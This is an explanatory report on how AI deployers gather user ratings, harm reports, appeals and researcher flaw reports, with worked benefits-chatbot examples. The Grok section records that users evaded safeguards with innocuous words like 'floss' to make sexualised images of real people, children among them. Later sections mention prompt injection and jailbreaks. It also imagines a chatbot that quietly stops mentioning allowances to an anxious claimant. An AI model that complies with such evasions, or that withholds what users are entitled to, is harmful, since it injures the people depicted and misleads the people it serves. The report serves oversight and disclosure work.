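Hong and colleagues found that users pressed "dislike" 65 times in 40,000 conversations. Users complained in words 199 times and dismissed the response 187 times, so together these clearest verbal signals were about six times as common as dislikes. Users also repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. In another 756 cases, they sent the next message too quickly to have read the answer.

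If every repeated or rephrased question meant a bad answer, the dislike button would be missing more than 99% of failures. But the software identified these questions mainly by how similar their wording was to the previous one. Someone who asks how much pension credit a couple can get, and then how much a single person can get, has asked two similar questions and may be happy with both answers. Hong and colleagues used a language model to check the matches, which should remove some of these cases. Every implicit signal has innocent explanations of this kind:

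| Signal | The obvious reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing or repeating a question | The answer was wrong or missed the point | The question was unclear, or the user wants another version |
| Leaving the conversation | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |
| Replying very quickly | The user didn't bother to read the answer | The first line was enough |
| Copying the answer | The answer was useful | The user is short of time, or wants to check it elsewhere |
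| Keeping an edit the AI made | The edit was good | The user will fix it later, or hasn't noticed the fault |
| Sharing the answer | The user liked it | The user is complaining about it |

Sharma and colleagues' interviewees described several of these cases. One said that when short of time they copy and paste the output without thinking about feedback. Others accept a poor answer and fix it by hand because that is faster than asking again. Both would look like success in a log. When a conversation goes badly, some restart it or switch to another company's chatbot, and a log might show only that they left. But someone who leaves right after complaining has probably given up. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended right after the assistant replied badly to the complaint.

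Which signals make sense also depends on the product. Nam and colleagues note that the share of suggestions people accept works well as a signal for tools that complete a line of code, where the programmer either takes the suggestion or doesn't. In a chat, there may be nothing to accept. If a tool edits a document, the team can check how much of the edit remains a day later, which at least separates edits people kept from those they accepted and then rewrote.

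*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers badly written prompts and refusals by the model as two other causes of negative replies. Both make it harder to count a model's failures from negative replies. If a claimant asks how to hide savings from the benefits office and the chatbot refuses, an angry reply doesn't mean that the chatbot failed.

A team can check how reliable a signal is in its own product by reading examples. Suppose reviewers read 200 conversations in which the user rephrased a question, and find that the previous answer was bad in 120. Rephrasing then indicates a bad answer 60% of the time. The reviewers should also read 200 conversations without any rephrasing, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask again.

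Language models can do some of this reading, but they tend to rate responses too favourably. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on equal numbers of responses that users had received well and badly. The most accurate model without special training, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good responses but only 62% of the bad ones. When the researchers let models answer "neutral", many chose that for the difficult bad cases. A model the researchers trained on users' reactions recognised 72% of the bad responses. Three people with customer service experience recognised 72% to 76% in a small sample, which suggests that some dissatisfaction leaves little trace in the text.

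### When most ratings are negative but most answers are good

Low response rates would do little harm if the people who responded were typical. Non-response bias is the error that arises when they aren't. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives 100,000 answers in a month, and 10% of them are bad. Users give a thumbs-down to 3% of the bad answers and a thumbs-up to 0.3% of the good ones, and never press the wrong button.

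- Of 10,000 bad answers, 300 get a thumbs-down.
- Of 90,000 good answers, 270 get a thumbs-up.

The team receives 570 ratings, of which 300 (53%) are negative, although the failure rate is 10%. More users would not reduce this difference, because with a million answers the team would have 5,700 ratings and 53% would still be negative.

Many teams accept that the level is wrong and watch the trend instead. This works if people's habits of rating stay the same. The table shows the starting point and three possible changes in the following month:

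| What happened | Bad answers | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Negative share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 300 | 270 | 53% |
| The chatbot got worse | 12% | 360 | 264 | 58% |
| A designer made the thumbs-down button larger, so 4% of bad answers get one | 10% | 400 | 270 | 60% |
| The chatbot made the same number of mistakes, but more convincingly | 10% | 120 | 270 | 31% |

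The larger button makes the chatbot look worse than the real decline does. The last row assumes that users at first recognised half the bad answers and gave 6% of those a thumbs-down, which produces the original 300. The new version writes more fluently, so users recognise only 2,000 bad answers and give 120 thumbs-downs. The ratings improve sharply, but just as many claimants get bad advice.

A team can therefore trust a trend only if the buttons, the mix of users and questions, and people's ability to spot mistakes have stayed roughly the same. An A/B test of the old and new versions controls for the buttons and the mix of users, but not for mistakes becoming harder to spot. The team also needs enough ratings. A rise from 300 to 360 is probably more than chance, but a deployer with a tenth of the traffic would see a rise from 30 to 36, which could easily be chance.

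The team can correct its estimate of the failure rate by drawing answers at random from the logs, rated or not, and having people who know the benefits rules grade them. If 50 of 500 are bad, the failure rate is about 10%, plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. At three minutes per answer, the grading takes 25 hours.

The sample also makes the ratings more useful between checks. Call the number of thumbs-down D, the number of thumbs-up U, and let k be how many times likelier a bad answer is to get a thumbs-down than a good answer is to get a thumbs-up. Then:

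failure rate = D / (D + k × U)

In the first month the sample gives a failure rate of 10%, so k must be 10. If users give 360 thumbs-down and 264 thumbs-up the next month, the estimated failure rate is 360 / (360 + 10 × 264), or 12%. This estimate is valid only while k stays the same, so the team should draw a new sample every few months and whenever it changes the model or the buttons.

An average can hide a high failure rate in a small group of questions. If questions that leave out the verb "to be" make up 5% of the total, a random sample of 500 would contain only about 25 of them. The team should therefore sample a few hundred more of these questions, report their failure rate separately, and count them as 5% of the total when it calculates the average.

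If a language model does the grading, the team has to correct for the model's mistakes too. Suppose it catches 61.5% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10.9% of good ones, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when predicting users' reactions. Of the 100,000 answers it would flag 6,150 bad ones and 9,810 good ones, and the team would think that 16% were bad. The correction is:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

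Here that is (0.160 − 0.109) / (0.615 − 0.109), or about 10%. The team has to measure both error rates on its own answers by having experts grade some of the answers the model graded.

### What happens to a rated conversation

People may hold back from rating because of what the company does with the conversation. With several leading chatbots, rating a response gives the company the conversation as well as the rating. A claimant asking about benefits may have described an illness, a debt or a violent partner in that conversation.

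OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that users of ChatGPT can opt out of training, but that if they then rate a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a similar exception for people who have turned off Keep Activity, the setting that saves their chats and allows Google to improve its models with them. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out the terms for personal Claude accounts. Claude Code's session survey works differently, because it separates the rating from the conversation:

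| Service | What the company receives | How long it keeps it | Can it use it for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | The entire conversation | Normally until the user deletes the chat, plus up to 30 days | Yes, even after an opt-out |
| Gemini, with Keep Activity off | The feedback, the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them | Up to 3 years, disconnected from the account | Yes |
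| Claude, personal account | The entire conversation | Up to 5 years | Yes, after removing the link to the user's ID |
| Claude Code session survey | Only the rating, unless the user separately agrees to send the transcript | Up to 6 months for the transcript | No |

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company's deletion rule doesn't cover chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Someone who rates an answer and later regrets it may therefore be unable to have the conversation deleted.

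A rating can also extend how long a company keeps a conversation. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a five-year retention period for people who let the company train on their chats. If people decline, Anthropic normally keeps their Claude Code data for up to 30 days, but if they send a report with the tool's feedback command, it keeps the transcript for five years. On business plans, Anthropic doesn't train on conversations by default, but when a user rates a conversation, the company may train on it and stores it for up to five years. The customer's account owner can switch off the rating buttons.

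Removing a name or account number from a conversation doesn't make it anonymous, because the remaining text may still identify the person. Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Specially trained people review the feedback the company receives.

When a user rates a response from Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft 365 office programs, Microsoft collects only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down until the user presses "Submit". It then receives the prompt and the response, and asks permission for anything more, such as the chat history or the files Copilot used. Where possible, the user can preview this material first. But at work or school, the organisation's IT administrator can see the feedback along with the user's name, which may discourage an employee from reporting a bad answer to an embarrassing question. For its consumer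 chatbot, Microsoft stores conversations for 18 months by default and lets users opt out of having them used for training.

These terms probably add to non-response bias, since people with the most sensitive conversations have the most reason not to rate them. A deployer that builds its own rating buttons can reduce this bias by recording only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then separately asking the user to share the conversation and showing exactly what the deployer would receive.

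Random sampling raises a harder privacy problem, because reviewers would read conversations that users didn't choose to submit. Hong and colleagues used logs only from people who had joined a voluntary programme, and removed identifying details before analysing them. This respects users' choices but brings back some selection bias, because volunteers may differ from other users. A deployer that samples from all users should tell them in advance, remove names and numbers, let only a few trained reviewers read the text, and delete it after grading.

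Privacy-preserving log analysis lets a team learn from all its conversations while its staff read few or none of them. Anthropic's Clio is one such tool. In a typical design, a language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, discards any group with too few people in it, and gives each remaining group a title. Staff see the titles and counts. The benefits team might learn that 900 people asked about housing costs last month and that a third of them had to rephrase the question, without seeing what any of them wrote.

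People may not be able to refuse this kind of analysis. Google, for example, states in its notice that a user's Gemini settings do not control whether it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. The method also can't replace expert grading, because a summary of a confident wrong answer looks much like a summary of a right one. Discarding small groups to protect the people in them also hides errors that affect only those groups. If the minimum is 50 people and the chatbot gives 12 carers the wrong rule about a rare allowance, those 12 conversations will never appear in the results.

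## Taking harm reports and appeals from users and affected people

The 12 carers whom the log analysis missed could report the wrong rule to the benefits team themselves, but they would need more than a thumbs-down button. The team can't tell from a thumbs-down who was harmed, whether the harm is continuing or how to reach the person. A carer may also discover the mistake weeks after closing the chat. People harmed by someone else's conversation, like the tenants in New York, can't rate it at all.

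Harm reports need their own form. People should be able to find it in the chatbot, on the deployer's website and in any letter the system helped produce.

### The form, field by field

The right-hand column shows how a carer's daughter might fill in the form:

| Field | Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | What did the system do, and when? | On 3 March the chatbot told my mother she had until the end of June to send her form. The deadline was the middle of May. |
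| Prompt and output | What did someone ask it, and what did it answer? | Screenshot attached. |
| Who was harmed, and how | Who did this affect, and what did it cost them? | My mother lost six weeks of payments, about £500, and is behind with her rent. |
| Severity | Is anyone in danger now? Can the harm still be put right? | Nobody is in danger. The office could backdate the claim. |
| Repeatability | Has it happened again? | I asked the next day and got the same date. |
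| Contact | May we contact you, and how? | Yes, by text message. |

Only the first field should be compulsory. Many people won't have the prompt and the output, and someone harmed by another person's conversation may never have seen either. If the reporter did use the chatbot, the form can offer to attach the conversation and show exactly what it would send. Software can add the date and the model version, since few users know the version. For images, a link is usually safer than a copy. The form should tell people not to upload sexual images of children, because sending a copy can be a crime.

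Factual questions on a report form measure severity better than a score out of five, since people may score the same harm differently. If someone answers that a person is in danger, the form should immediately show the number of a staffed phone line. Staff can use the other answers to decide which reports to handle first.

Repeatability is hard to judge because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the wrong deadline appears in one answer out of five. A staff member who asks three times has a 51% chance of seeing only correct answers, and might close the report as a mistake. It takes 14 tries to bring that chance below 5%. Reporters should not have to do this testing, so the question about repeatability is optional.

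Some people will want to report anonymously. A claimant may fear that complaining will affect their claim, and an employee may not want a manager to know what they asked. The team can give each anonymous reporter a reference number and a web page where they can check for questions and replies. However, the team can't backdate a payment for someone it can't identify.

### WeAudit

People often sense that an output is harmful without being able to explain why. For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched 11 people look for harmful outputs from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. All 11, ten of whom had never used such a tool, struggled to say what was harmful and why. One compared pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" and noticed that the poor people all wore the same style of clothes, but didn't know how to describe the problem. The researchers also interviewed seven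 practitioners who ask outsiders to test their companies' AI products. The practitioners wanted to know what the user had seen, why it could be harmful, and to whom.

The team built a form around those questions and added one about what the output would look like with the problem fixed. Developers don't have to adopt the suggested fix, but it often shows what the person was objecting to. Users can label the type of harm and the group affected, and tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity or people they know.

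In the main trial, 45 students at a US university used the tool for 40 minutes. They then had three weeks to discuss the reports on a forum, and 17 of them did. The students wrote 164 reports, and 31 of the 45 said the form's structure helped them express their thoughts. They tried about five sets of prompts for each report they sent. The first report took more than 12 minutes on average, and few people would spend that long on a complaint outside a classroom.

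Examples of earlier findings helped the students get started. Those who opened more examples sent more reports for each prompt they tried, but they often submitted close variations on what they had read. About 69% of the labels for affected groups were race or gender, and some combinations, such as education with disability, never appeared. A team that puts examples on its form should change them regularly, or most of the reports it receives will repeat faults it already knows about.

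Deng and colleagues then paid 84 other people to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers agreed that they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful, which is weaker than agreeing that it was harmful. Low agreement was usually due to unclear writing. But in a few cases every researcher understood the harm and most checkers did not, perhaps because few checkers belonged to the reporter's group. A company that discarded reports by majority vote would lose some of the knowledge it had sought from outsiders.

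Finally, ten practitioners, three of them from the earlier interviews, read the reports. All found information they thought they could act on. Several singled out the explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom. One said the tick boxes about identity would let a team give some reports more weight without collecting demographic data. Practitioners also valued comments in which other students expressed surprise, and one said that surprise predicts which problems will attract media attention. Deng and colleagues point out that prioritizing problems for this reason serves the company's reputation more than the people harmed.

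Some students found it hard to judge harm without knowing who would see an image and what it was for, and the form didn't ask about either. Three practitioners wanted a severity scale. Practitioners also wanted tools for making sense of large numbers of written reports, because people can read 164 reports but not 100,000. The practitioners were reading reports about a model that wasn't theirs and imagining how they would use them. The researchers did not try the form in a live product, so nobody has shown that it leads to more repairs.

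### When the people harmed are not users

Users of the main chatbots can flag an answer inside the chat. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also take reports from people without an account. OpenAI has a web form for reporting content and a separate process for people who want their personal data removed from ChatGPT's answers. Google accepts legal removal requests about its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic's safety team takes reports by email. Someone who finds a false and damaging statement about themselves must first work out whether it is a safety, privacy or legal matter. If they report it by email, nothing prompts them for the details that staff will need.

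The case of Grok, a chatbot developed by xAI, shows how little such routes may catch. The fullest account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation under the country's private-sector privacy law, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In late December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, the social network run by its sister company, including those that other people had posted. Users got around the safeguards with innocuous words such as "paint" or "floss", and Grok made sexualised images of real people, some of them children. Many of these images were public because users could request them from the @Grok account in a thread on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than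 23,000 of children.

People could appear in the pictures without ever having used Grok, or even X. They could report a post if they came across it, but most of the pressure on the companies came through other channels. X told the commissioner that it started its crisis procedure on 28 December, after people raised concerns publicly. On 2 January the French government flagged "clearly illegal" content, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Journalists and non-profits could document the problem because so many of the images were public.

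Formal reports seem to have reached only a small part of Grok's sexualised images. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts because of reports from users in Canada. If Canadians accounted for just 1% of the estimated 3 million images, that would be 30,000. The difference is very large, though the numbers aren't directly comparable, because many sexualised images would not have met X's criteria for removal, users never posted some of them, and X also found posts through its own searches. xAI could not give a figure for Grok's separate app and website, and said it had no reliable way to produce one. Images made there stay private unless the user shares them, so the person depicted may not know there is anything to report.

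On 8 January, xAI blocked the @Grok account from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. It told the commissioner that it extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. There is some evidence that the account then posted fewer sexualised images. AI Forensics, another non-profit, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the 20,000 images it analysed from the week to 1 January, but in close to 10% of a sample from 13 and 14 January. These figures don't distinguish the effect of the block from that of the paywall, and minimal clothing is only a rough sign of abuse. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* also describes a reduction on the public account.

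*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes tests by nine reporters after X announced the new curbs. Grok still sometimes made such images, even when the reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. In March, X told the commissioner that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner found this unconvincing because X didn't give the original number, and xAI gave no measurements for the app and website. He also criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce technical measures.

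The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and regular checks for new abuse. "I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said of the suspension, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. By then xAI had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and placed further limits on free users. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

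AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. Virginia alleges that the limit on free users "simply made that generation profitable", and that people could still make the images through the app and website after X announced its changes. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics and acts against their accounts.

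Removing a reported post helps the person in it, but other users can still make more. To fix the fault, someone has to notice a pattern in the reported posts, such as the word "floss", and tell the people who maintain the model, who in this case worked for a different company from the one that received reports on X. The split between the companies also affected the British regulator, Ofcom, which opened an investigation into X in January. By February it had concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Since October, it has concentrated on illegal content and on X's systems for handling reports and complaints (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

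A reporting route for people in this position should work without an account and accept a link instead of a prompt. Each report should trigger a search for copies, and staff should be able to block further edits of the same photograph. The US Take It Down Act covers part of this. Since May 2026, it has required platforms that host users' posts to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms can meet this deadline even if nobody changes the image generator.

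### Appealing a decision

The carer in the example needs an appeal as well as a harm report. If the team corrects the deadline the chatbot gives, later carers benefit, but this carer gets her six weeks of payments only if someone reopens her claim. An organisation that sends both kinds of message to one inbox may treat hers only as feedback and let the time limit for her appeal run out.

An appeal requires notice of the decision, reasons that the person can dispute, and a human with the power to reverse it. Michigan's unemployment agency failed on all three. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used software called MiDAS to identify fraud by people claiming benefits, often with no staff involved. According to the claimants' allegations, which a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS sent a questionnaire to each person it flagged, often to an online account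 that they had stopped checking after their benefits ended. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days could automatically receive a finding of fraud. Penalties were as high as four times the benefits, and some people learned of the finding only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. By then, the deadline to appeal had usually passed.

The messages also didn't explain why the agency suspected fraud. One alleged cause of these suspicions was that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would treat them as having earned $500 in every week, including the eight in which they had truthfully reported no income. The claimant could have answered with a final payslip if the notice had listed those supposed earnings,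 but a notice that mentioned only "fraud" gave them no specific claim to disprove.

The agency later reviewed its findings from this period, and *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), in IEEE Spectrum, reports the results. Of the 40,195 findings that the software made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff played some part, 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have helped, but the cases that reached staff may also have been different. Either way, a human who approves what the software suggests is a poor safeguard. The person who hears an appeal needs the original evidence, enough time to read it, and authority to cancel the decision and pause any penalty.

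Appeals also provide unusually good feedback, because in each one a person checks the system's decision against evidence. Suppose the benefits office uses AI to assess claims and refuses 10,000 of them in a year. If 500 people appeal and 200 win, the reversal rate (the share of appeals that succeed) is 40%. The error rate across all 10,000 refusals could be lower, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But more than 200 refusals were probably wrong, because many people with strong cases never appeal.

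The office can find out by having staff review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If 30 out of 300 are wrong, then about 10% of the 9,500 unappealed refusals, or 950, are wrong. Adding the 200 successful appeals gives about 1,150 wrong refusals, or 11.5% of all refusals. Michigan's review had the same advantage over a reversal rate, because it didn't depend on who had managed to appeal.

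Staff should also record why each appeal succeeded. If the claimant supplied a new document, the system's original decision may have been reasonable given the information available. If the system misread a document already in the file, the developer has something to fix. Sixty reversals that all involve rental income would suggest a problem with a particular rule. A falling reversal rate could mean that decisions are improving or that the people hearing appeals have started to defer to the software. The office can check by giving these reviewers cases that other experts have already decided, without showing them the system's answer.

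### Harms that nobody notices

Forms and appeals depend on somebody realising that something went wrong. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that harm is difficult to identify when a chatbot adapts to each user. Auditors usually test a system that has no memory of earlier conversations, so they may miss behaviour that develops over months of use. They also tend to define harm for a whole group, such as women or Black users, although members of a group can disagree about the same answer. A person's view can also change. Cha gives the example of someone who at first likes food recommendations from their own culture but later finds them reductive.

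Cha limits the argument to harms that people can recognise and report. Harms that people don't recognise are even harder to find, and WeAudit's trial suggests that they are easy to miss. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with Stable Diffusion's pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with its much higher-quality pictures of "Indian people". About three-quarters of the students' reports compared the results of different prompts. Other students noticed a problem only when they looked back through their prompts. Someone using a chatbot at home has little reason to make such comparisons.

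Long conversations make this worse because there may be no single bad answer. Suppose a claimant tells the benefits chatbot several times that long forms make them anxious. The chatbot remembers this and gradually stops mentioning allowances that require long forms. Every answer is accurate, and the claimant finds the chatbot considerate and rates it highly, but they never hear about £40 a week they could have claimed. An auditor who asks the same question from a new account gets the full list of allowances and finds no fault.

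This objection applies to audits as they are usually done, and better ones could catch some of these cases. Testers can write histories for invented users and ask the chatbot the same questions with each history. With permission, a deployer can also ask the chatbot a real user's question with and without the stored history, and have an expert compare the answers. In the example, the missing allowance would show up straight away. Choosing which histories to test is difficult, since a chatbot may remember hundreds of details about a person and any combination could matter. An expert would also have to decide whether each difference is a harm or an adaptation the user wanted.

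Cha would rather give users more control during the conversation. They could mark an answer as harmful when they receive it, explain why if they want to, and accept, change or reject descriptions of harm written by other people. For example, someone who reads that other claimants had missed an allowance might check their own case. But people the chatbot serves badly by default would have to make the most corrections, and might have to reveal the most about themselves to do so. Cha therefore wants participation to be voluntary, and also warns that companies may ignore what people report. The proposal is untested, and Cha doesn't estimate how common such harms are.

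Other people sometimes notice problems that users miss. A welfare adviser who sees 30 claimants a month may realise that none of those who use the chatbot have heard of a particular allowance. The deployer can invite advisers, relatives and support workers to use the harm report form, and can accept a report about a pattern even if nobody can supply a prompt.

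## Taking flaw reports from independent researchers

A welfare adviser may suspect that a chatbot gives some claimants worse answers than others. A researcher can test this by asking the same questions in different ways and counting the errors, as Harvey and colleagues did with Rufus. But the researcher's report will change nothing unless someone at the developer or deployer accepts it, and the researcher may never write it if testing the system could lead to a lawsuit. Software companies have dealt with both problems for decades, and most proposals for AI build on their methods.

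### Coordinated disclosure in software

Suppose a researcher finds a fault on a benefits website that lets one claimant read another's file. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports it privately to the organisation that runs the site. The organisation acknowledges the report, reproduces the fault and fixes it, and then both publish what went wrong. The initial secrecy protects claimants from anyone who would exploit the fault. Other organisations with the same software can install the fix once the details are published, and the prospect of publication gives a slow organisation a reason to hurry.

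An organisation that accepts such reports under published rules runs a vulnerability disclosure programme. If it also pays for valid reports, the programme is a bug bounty. The rules may include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test the system in good faith. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research showing that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend on its own security work. That research also records complaints from researchers about slow replies, disputes over severity and too little feedback.

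### Where AI flaws differ

A model's flaws can come and go between tries, whereas ordinary software bugs usually reappear when someone repeats the same steps, so a report of a model flaw needs a failure rate. In its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) pays for reports that an attacker's text can take over a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. Showing this takes many trials. If an attack works in 6 of 10 tries, the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%. If it works in 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

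Requiring flaws to occur at a minimum rate keeps out reports that the company can't reproduce, but it also excludes some serious flaws. If an attack works one time in five and 10,000 agents read the attacker's text, it will succeed against about 2,000 of them. Because a model's answers vary, one correct answer doesn't prove that a repair worked.

Some AI flaws have no patch. A programmer can usually find and correct the code that exposes a claimant's file, but a model's weakness with a dialect isn't in any particular line of code. The developer can add a filter, change the instructions or retrain the model, but each of these may work for some wordings of a question and not for others. This makes it hard to decide when to publish the flaw, which is the last step of coordinated disclosure. Publishing without a complete fix may give attackers a method that works, while waiting for one may mean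 never publishing. This dilemma hardly exists for the dialect fault, because nobody can exploit it and claimants would be better off knowing about it.

One flaw may also affect many developers' models. Software has a similar problem because companies build the same components into different products, but coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University pass reports to all the affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports of AI flaws often go to a single company, and the person who found the flaw doesn't check whether other companies' systems share it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

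### The 2025 proposal

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a reporting system designed for AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the proposal. Researchers would fill in a standard report, developers would run disclosure programmes that protect the people who report, and a new centre would pass each report to everyone affected.

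The table lists the report's main fields. The right-hand column shows how a researcher might report the dialect fault in the benefits chatbot, with invented figures:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The benefits chatbot on the public website, used without an account |
| Time | 3 to 5 March |
| Description | The chatbot gives the rules for the wrong benefit when a question leaves out the verb "to be". |
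| How to reproduce it | Attached are 50 pairs of questions that differ only in the verb. Start a new chat for each. |
| How often it happens | Wrong in 34 of 50 questions without the verb, and in 3 of 50 with it |
| Policy violated | The office's commitment to serve all claimants equally |
| Tags for setting priorities | Unequal performance; wrong advice on money; no attacker needed |

The failure rates are the most persuasive part of the report. A deployer might dismiss a single wrong answer as chance, but 34 errors against 3 is strong evidence that the missing verb causes them.

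Each developer would accept these reports through a channel that lets reporters stay anonymous and keep in touch with the company while it reproduces and fixes the flaw, which is difficult if the company offers only an email address. Longpre and Appel also want companies to extend their bug bounties, many of which cover only security, to safety and trustworthiness flaws, which would include the dialect fault.

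The safe harbour addresses a conflict between testing and many companies' terms of service, which may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A researcher who used a script to send the 50 pairs of questions might break the second rule. Under the proposal, a company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules for testing. Stanford HAI describes the protection as also covering punitive account bans. A ban is more likely than a lawsuit and can be just as effective, since a researcher without an account can't finish the study. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has long sought similar protection for people who study social media platforms.

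The centre would send each report of a shared flaw to the developers, data suppliers, hosting services, app makers and public agencies concerned, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to keep them secret and handle requests for extensions. If an attack works on three companies' models, and one company fixes its model in two weeks and publishes the details, users of the other two are exposed. The centre could set one publication date for all three. However, a collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for attackers, and every additional recipient could leak the report.

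### What exists now

Some of the people behind the proposal have since built a reporting tool. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only 3 allowed anonymous reports, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Companies said they needed to know whether a reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two of the forms collected this. Most also recorded only the model's name or left other details to free text. People can use Claude, for example, in several versions and through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products, and a developer may be unable to reproduce a flaw without knowing which of these the reporter used.

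The researchers then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. A reporter first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The first two answers determine which further questions appear, so someone reporting the dialect fault would not have to describe an attacker. If the third answer is yes, the form ends the report and directs the person to the proper authorities.

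At the end, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the systems the reporter named. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the report and sends it privately. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which reduces the risk that comes with storing reports centrally. Reports are machine-readable, so recipients can load them straight into their own systems, though small companies may lack the staff to set this up.

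When Zhu and colleagues launched FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, not yet the centre that the proposal described. It leaves reporters to decide who receives their reports, and relies on bodies such as CERT to agree on dates with the companies affected. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found, but those sessions tested the form, not the response to the reports.

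Legal protection has advanced further. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). An organisation that adopts it exempts good-faith research from any terms of service that would interfere and promises not to sue, according to HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else brings a claim against them over authorised work, as Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports.

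This promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. If a benefits office adopted it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the promise would not bind that company. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. A company could still sue a researcher or close their account, and it is less clear that a study of bad benefits advice would count as security research.

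### How many companies accept AI flaws

Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, meaning companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the list from product categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for policies up to August 2025. Their percentages are easy to misread because they refer to different totals:

| Finding | Count | Share | Share of what |
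|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure channel | 96 | 36% | 264 vendors |
| Policy mentions AI flaws or products | 48 | 18% | 264 vendors |
| Prompt injection in scope | 10 | 71% | 14 mentions in policies |
| Harmful or insecure output in scope | 10 | 45% | 22 mentions in policies |
| Jailbreaks in scope | 3 | 27% | 11 mentions in policies |
| Hallucination in scope | 1 | 14% | 7 mentions in policies |

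(In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A jailbreak gets a model to break its own rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

The 27% for jailbreaks means that 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Those 3 are about 1% of all the vendors. In some places Piao and colleagues instead give 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but the counts support the figures in the table.

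The other vendors didn't necessarily refuse reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed some, including one involving prompt injection. Researchers could not have known this from the policy. The 36% share of companies with no channel may also be slightly too high, because the team could have missed some channels and two of the companies may have closed. The share varied widely by type of company, with 8% of model suppliers and 68% of data science platform vendors having no channel.

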